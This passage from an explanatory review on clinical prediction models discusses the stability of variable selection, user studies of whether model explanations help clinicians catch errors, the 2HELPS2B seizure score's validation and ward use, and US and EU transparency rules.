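This example shows that methods can disagree completely, but not how often they disagree for real patients. A hospital could find out by running two methods on data from a few hundred of its own patients and counting how often both rank the same variable as most important. When they don't, showing the doctor only one explanation would hide the disagreement.

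### Ways to make the result more stable

Stability selection, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, makes repetition part of choosing the variables. The program draws half of the patients at random, runs the lasso or another selection method, and repeats this many times. The developers keep only variables that the method chose in more than a set share t of the runs. If each run chooses q of p candidates on average, then under certain assumptions the expected number of pure-noise variables on the final list is at most

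q² / ((2t − 1) × p)

With 50 genes chosen from 5,000 in each run and a threshold of 90%, that is 0.6, or less than one false gene.

In Michiels and colleagues' resampling, only 24 of the 564 genes that made at least one list made more than half of the lists, which suggests how much such a rule would remove. But the guarantee covers only noise variables, so where more than a thousand genes are related to the outcome, it doesn't show that the selected genes matter more than the rest. Stability selection can also discard important variables. If half-samples behaved like the bootstrap resamples, markers A and B would each appear in about 54% of the runs, so a 90% threshold would remove both, although the hospital needs one of them. Developers should therefore look for variables that can replace each other and report them as a group.

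Reporting resampling results shows readers how unstable a model is without changing the model. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends at least 200 bootstrap resamples, each as large as the original dataset. Developers must repeat every step on each resample, including variable selection, and then plot the range of predicted risks for each patient. A table of how often each variable was selected would take little extra work.

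Averaging the bootstrap models' predictions makes the predicted risks more stable, but it replaces one readable model with hundreds. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using the bootstrap samples during training instead, so that a single model gains some of the stability of the average.

Developers can remove the randomness from local surrogates. DLIME, one of the variants that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list, replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure that clusters similar cases, so the same patient always gets the same explanation. Fixing the random seed in ordinary LIME would also make the explanation repeatable, but no more trustworthy. DLIME may miss subtle patterns in the complex model. Generating more artificial patients is usually a better remedy, because quadrupling their number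 roughly halves the random variation and requires only more computing time.

Real patients are harder to find, and a study would need 25 times as many of them, about 1,900 instead of 77, to reduce the chance variation in a gene's correlation from 0.1 to 0.02. Larger samples also help with interchangeable variables. With 20,000 patients and the same penalty, the lasso would keep both A and B in about 70% of resamples, instead of 8%.

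### When an unstable list is good enough

Kim's results also support the main reply to these criticisms, that different lists can still give the same predictions. Two signatures, each derived from 100 patients, classified 83% of test patients the same way, even though lists from such small groups had almost no genes in common. With 500 patients, agreement rose to 97%. Kim concludes that 200 to 300 patients are enough for consistent prediction.

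But signatures can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. With 500 training patients, the best of Kim's three methods still misclassified 35% of test patients on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Signatures that agree this often must misclassify many of the same patients, probably because most of them measure how fast the tumour is growing.

The reply is therefore sound for a model that only has to predict, provided that developers test the finished model on new patients. Van 't Veer's signature passed part of such a test. Michiels and colleagues report that, in 307 other patients, it correctly classified 90% of those whose cancer spread, but only 42% of those whose cancer did not. The unstable gene list contained a real signal, though many women whose cancer did not spread would have been wrongly warned that they were at high risk. These figures hold whether or not another study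 would have picked the same 70 genes.

The choice of gene set does matter to a laboratory deciding which genes to study. Ein-Dor and colleagues found seven other sets of 70 genes in the same data that predicted about as well as the top 70, including one made up of the genes ranked 701 to 770. With only 19 test patients, they could not have detected small differences between the sets. Even so, they warn against treating the top 70 as the main candidates for new cancer drugs. They name several genes with known roles in cancer that ranked between 92 and 502, which a laboratory working only from the published list would have missed.

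## Whether clinicians decide better with simplified models and explanations

A simplified model can be accurate, faithful and stable and still make no difference to patients, because its effect depends on what clinicians do with it. Researchers have measured whether people can predict the model's output, whether they trust it, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they make the right decisions. Suppose a model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in everyone over 80. A doctor may learn to predict that it will give an 85-year-old a high risk, and trust it more because it behaves as expected, without noticing that the estimate is too high. Even a doctor who notices the error may choose the wrong treatment.

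### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In the first experiment, the model used either two variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients. The 1,250 participants in this experiment were randomly assigned to one of these four versions or to a fifth group with no model. The four versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

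For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed its predictions most accurately. They also rated their confidence in their model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-variable black box did, though a second experiment found no significant difference. But they did not follow their model's predictions any more closely. Doing so would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

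To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the coefficients could have spotted the problem, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices ten times lower, gave the same result.

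The likely reason is that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own prices before learning there was a model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 participants, a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made people correct the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. A hospital could take both precautions without a readable model, by asking doctors for their own estimate first and flagging unusual patients.

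The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the readable two-variable model and the eight-variable black box. Describing the black box as a human expert made no significant difference either.

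Doctors know far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so they might notice more mistakes. But they also work under time pressure, which could make a screen full of numbers more distracting. Readability did help the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom test after seeing from the coefficients where the model would fail, and Caruana and colleagues' doctors found the asthma error by studying a model before anyone used it. Reading a model may therefore be more useful during development than while a patient is waiting.

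### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased AI model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to review descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with the model's predictions, which were systematically biased for three of the six. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

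Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction. Yet with the biased model, those who saw heatmaps did only about two points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heatmaps may therefore have prevented part of the 11-point loss, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it.

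A surrogate might have worked better than a heatmap here, because a rule such as "over 80, therefore pneumonia" is much easier to recognise as wrong than a bright patch over the ribs. But the apartment experiments suggest that people may not act on a fault even when they can see it.

Heatmaps also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

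Other studies do report a benefit, but it matters whether the AI's advice was correct. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that persuaded clinicians to agree would have raised their accuracy.

An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy just by persuading them to accept more of an AI's advice, even when some of that advice is wrong. Suppose an AI gives the right yes-or-no answer for 850 of 1,000 patients, and an explanation makes doctors accept an extra 10% of its right answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones. Then 85 more patients get the right decision and 15 more get the wrong one. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points, although the doctors are no better at recognising the AI's mistakes. If the 15 all belong to one group, such as patients over 80, that group is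 worse off.

A trial therefore needs to report results separately for correct and wrong predictions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The radiologists whom Hatherley and colleagues cite are an exception. With heatmaps, they followed correct predictions more often and overruled more of the wrong ones.

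The effect of explanations also seems to depend on the user's experience. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experts gained no significant benefit. In a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, whereas experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. Both results would make sense if people who know less rely more on the explanation, which would help them when the AI is right and harm them when it is wrong.

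### What clinicians think of rules and local surrogates

Studies of rules and local surrogates often measure people's opinions rather than their decisions. One experiment covered by the review of medical imaging randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

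Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians about five synthetic patients. A deep network had flagged all five as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw three explanations of each prediction: a list of feature contributions from integrated gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule from Anchors. Under one rule, the patient would almost certainly stay in the top 5% for risk as long as they were receiving extra oxygen and had a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

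Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages were as follows:

| Explanation | Increased my trust in the predictions | Increased my understanding of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Brown and colleagues recommend contributions as the main type of explanation, but their study design favoured this type. The list of contributions included every variable that appeared in the other two explanations, so it often gave clinicians more information. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no false alarms to notice. The study did not test whether participants could predict the network's output, so the ratings show only that they felt they understood it better.

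Clinicians also wanted short explanations. Of the 38 who answered, 32 preferred a rule with only the few most important conditions. But Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that shortening an explanation can make it less fair.

Trust ratings vary between studies and do not always predict behaviour. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, from 2023, found that explanations did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding, although some participants may have rushed the questionnaire. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but still relied on it.

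Most of the evidence on point scores is also about preferences. The 18 clinicians who compared AgentScore's one-point checklists with FasterRisk's scores found the checklists easier to apply at the bedside in 71% of comparisons. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did not measure whether the clinicians made fewer mistakes adding up points with the checklists. None of these experiments compares how clinicians decide with a point score and with a black box, or with a distilled student and with its teacher.

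### A seizure score from development to the ward

After a stroke or another brain injury, patients can have seizures with no outward signs. Only an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, can detect them. Continuous monitoring is expensive and needs trained staff, so hospitals have to decide how long to monitor each patient.

2HELPS2B is a point score for this decision. Its developers applied RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's method for finding whole-number points, to 5,427 EEG recordings. The score gives one point for a previous seizure, one for each of four EEG patterns, and two for a fifth pattern, brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be seizures. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the printed risks follow a simple formula:

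Risk of seizure = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six hospitals, of whom 471 had a seizure during monitoring:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

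The score ranked new patients nearly as well as those in the original data, with a C statistic of 0.804 compared with 0.819. It slightly underestimated risk at every level from 1 point upwards, but its overall calibration error of 4.0% met the target of less than 5%. These results are good evidence that the score works outside the data used to build it. However, the test was retrospective, nearly half the patients came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers assumed that any finding missing from the records was absent.

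Struck and colleagues then studied how soon staff could stop monitoring. Among patients with no seizure and 0 points in the first hour, 3.1% had a seizure within 72 hours. They therefore recommend one hour of monitoring for patients with 0 points, 12 hours for those with 1, and at least 24 hours for those with 2 or more.

*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a news article by Kingery from Rudin's university, reports that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% after two hospitals had used the score for a year, saving $6.1 million. It says this allowed nearly three times as many patients to be monitored, which is roughly what you would expect if each patient needs only 36.4% of the previous time. The article gives no comparison group and no figures for deaths or missed seizures, so the claim that the scorecard is saving lives has little support.

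Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, give more detail. In January 2025, three hospital sites in Texas began adding the score and the recommended monitoring time to their EEG reports. The researchers compared patients from the two months before the change with patients from the four months after it, leaving out those who had seizures. The average hours of monitoring were as follows:

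| Points | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report a reduction of 22.5%, but this figure matches a comparison of December, which had the higher average of the two months before the change, with February, which had the lowest average of the months after it. Across all the patients in the table, the average fell by 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. If the mix of scores had been the same in both periods, the average would have fallen by about 20%.

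Monitoring still lasted much longer than recommended, especially for patients with 0 points. The doctors could see both the score and the recommendation, but often continued monitoring anyway. They sometimes had good reason, because seven of the 101 patients in the second period were being monitored after a cardiac arrest, and Struck and colleagues had excluded such patients from their test.

The evidence on safety is weaker. None of the 101 patients, all with 2 points or fewer, had a seizure during monitoring. Struck and colleagues' predicted risks imply about 16 seizures in such a group, including about ten among the 38 patients with 2 points, whom they class as high-risk. The 18 patients who had seizures were also the only patients in that period who scored above 2. Such a perfect split is suspicious. Staff may have known about the seizures when they assigned the points, or the shorter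 recordings may have missed some seizures. Valaparla and colleagues also found no reports of visible seizures after monitoring ended, but the EEG is meant to detect seizures without visible signs.

The study had no control group, and the EEG specialists received training and reminders along with the score. A black box that gave the same recommended hours might have shortened monitoring just as much. The score does have the practical advantage that staff can calculate it from an EEG report without software. Valaparla and colleagues say it also made the reports clearer to doctors with little EEG training.

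### Students and post hoc explanations in practice

In their clinical studies of distilled student models, Che, Li, Lan and their colleagues tested how well the models predicted but did not measure their effect on care.

Reports on post hoc explanations also tend not to measure what clinicians decide. *Development and external evaluation of an interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction* describes an online calculator that shows each patient's risk of organ failure in acute pancreatitis, with a SHAP explanation. Four clinicians gave informal feedback on this research prototype, but the study recorded no decisions.

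In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital used SHAP in daily work to explain nurses' shifts rather than predictions about patients. Of 156 nurses, 82 looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more were more satisfied. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the study did not test whether anyone understood the explanations.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shows one way to make uninformative explanations, which a trial needs for comparison. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the variables without telling the doctors.

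### What American and European rules ask for

American law has no general requirement that developers explain clinical software, but it gives them a reason to do so. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, data and validation.

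A point score can easily meet the condition about independent review, because a doctor can check every point. A surrogate gives the doctor something to review, but what it shows may not be the basis for the recommendation. The law sets no minimum fidelity, so developers who rely on a surrogate can't be sure it meets the condition.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing such a system must also be able to recognise the danger of relying on it too much. Under the act, these rules apply from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. The act doesn't prescribe a method, so a surrogate model, together with information about the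 system's accuracy and limits, could help a developer comply.

The act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for significant decisions based on certain listed uses of AI. The list includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices. If a triage system placed a patient low in the queue, the patient could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer would be false if it relied on a surrogate model that identified the wrong variable.
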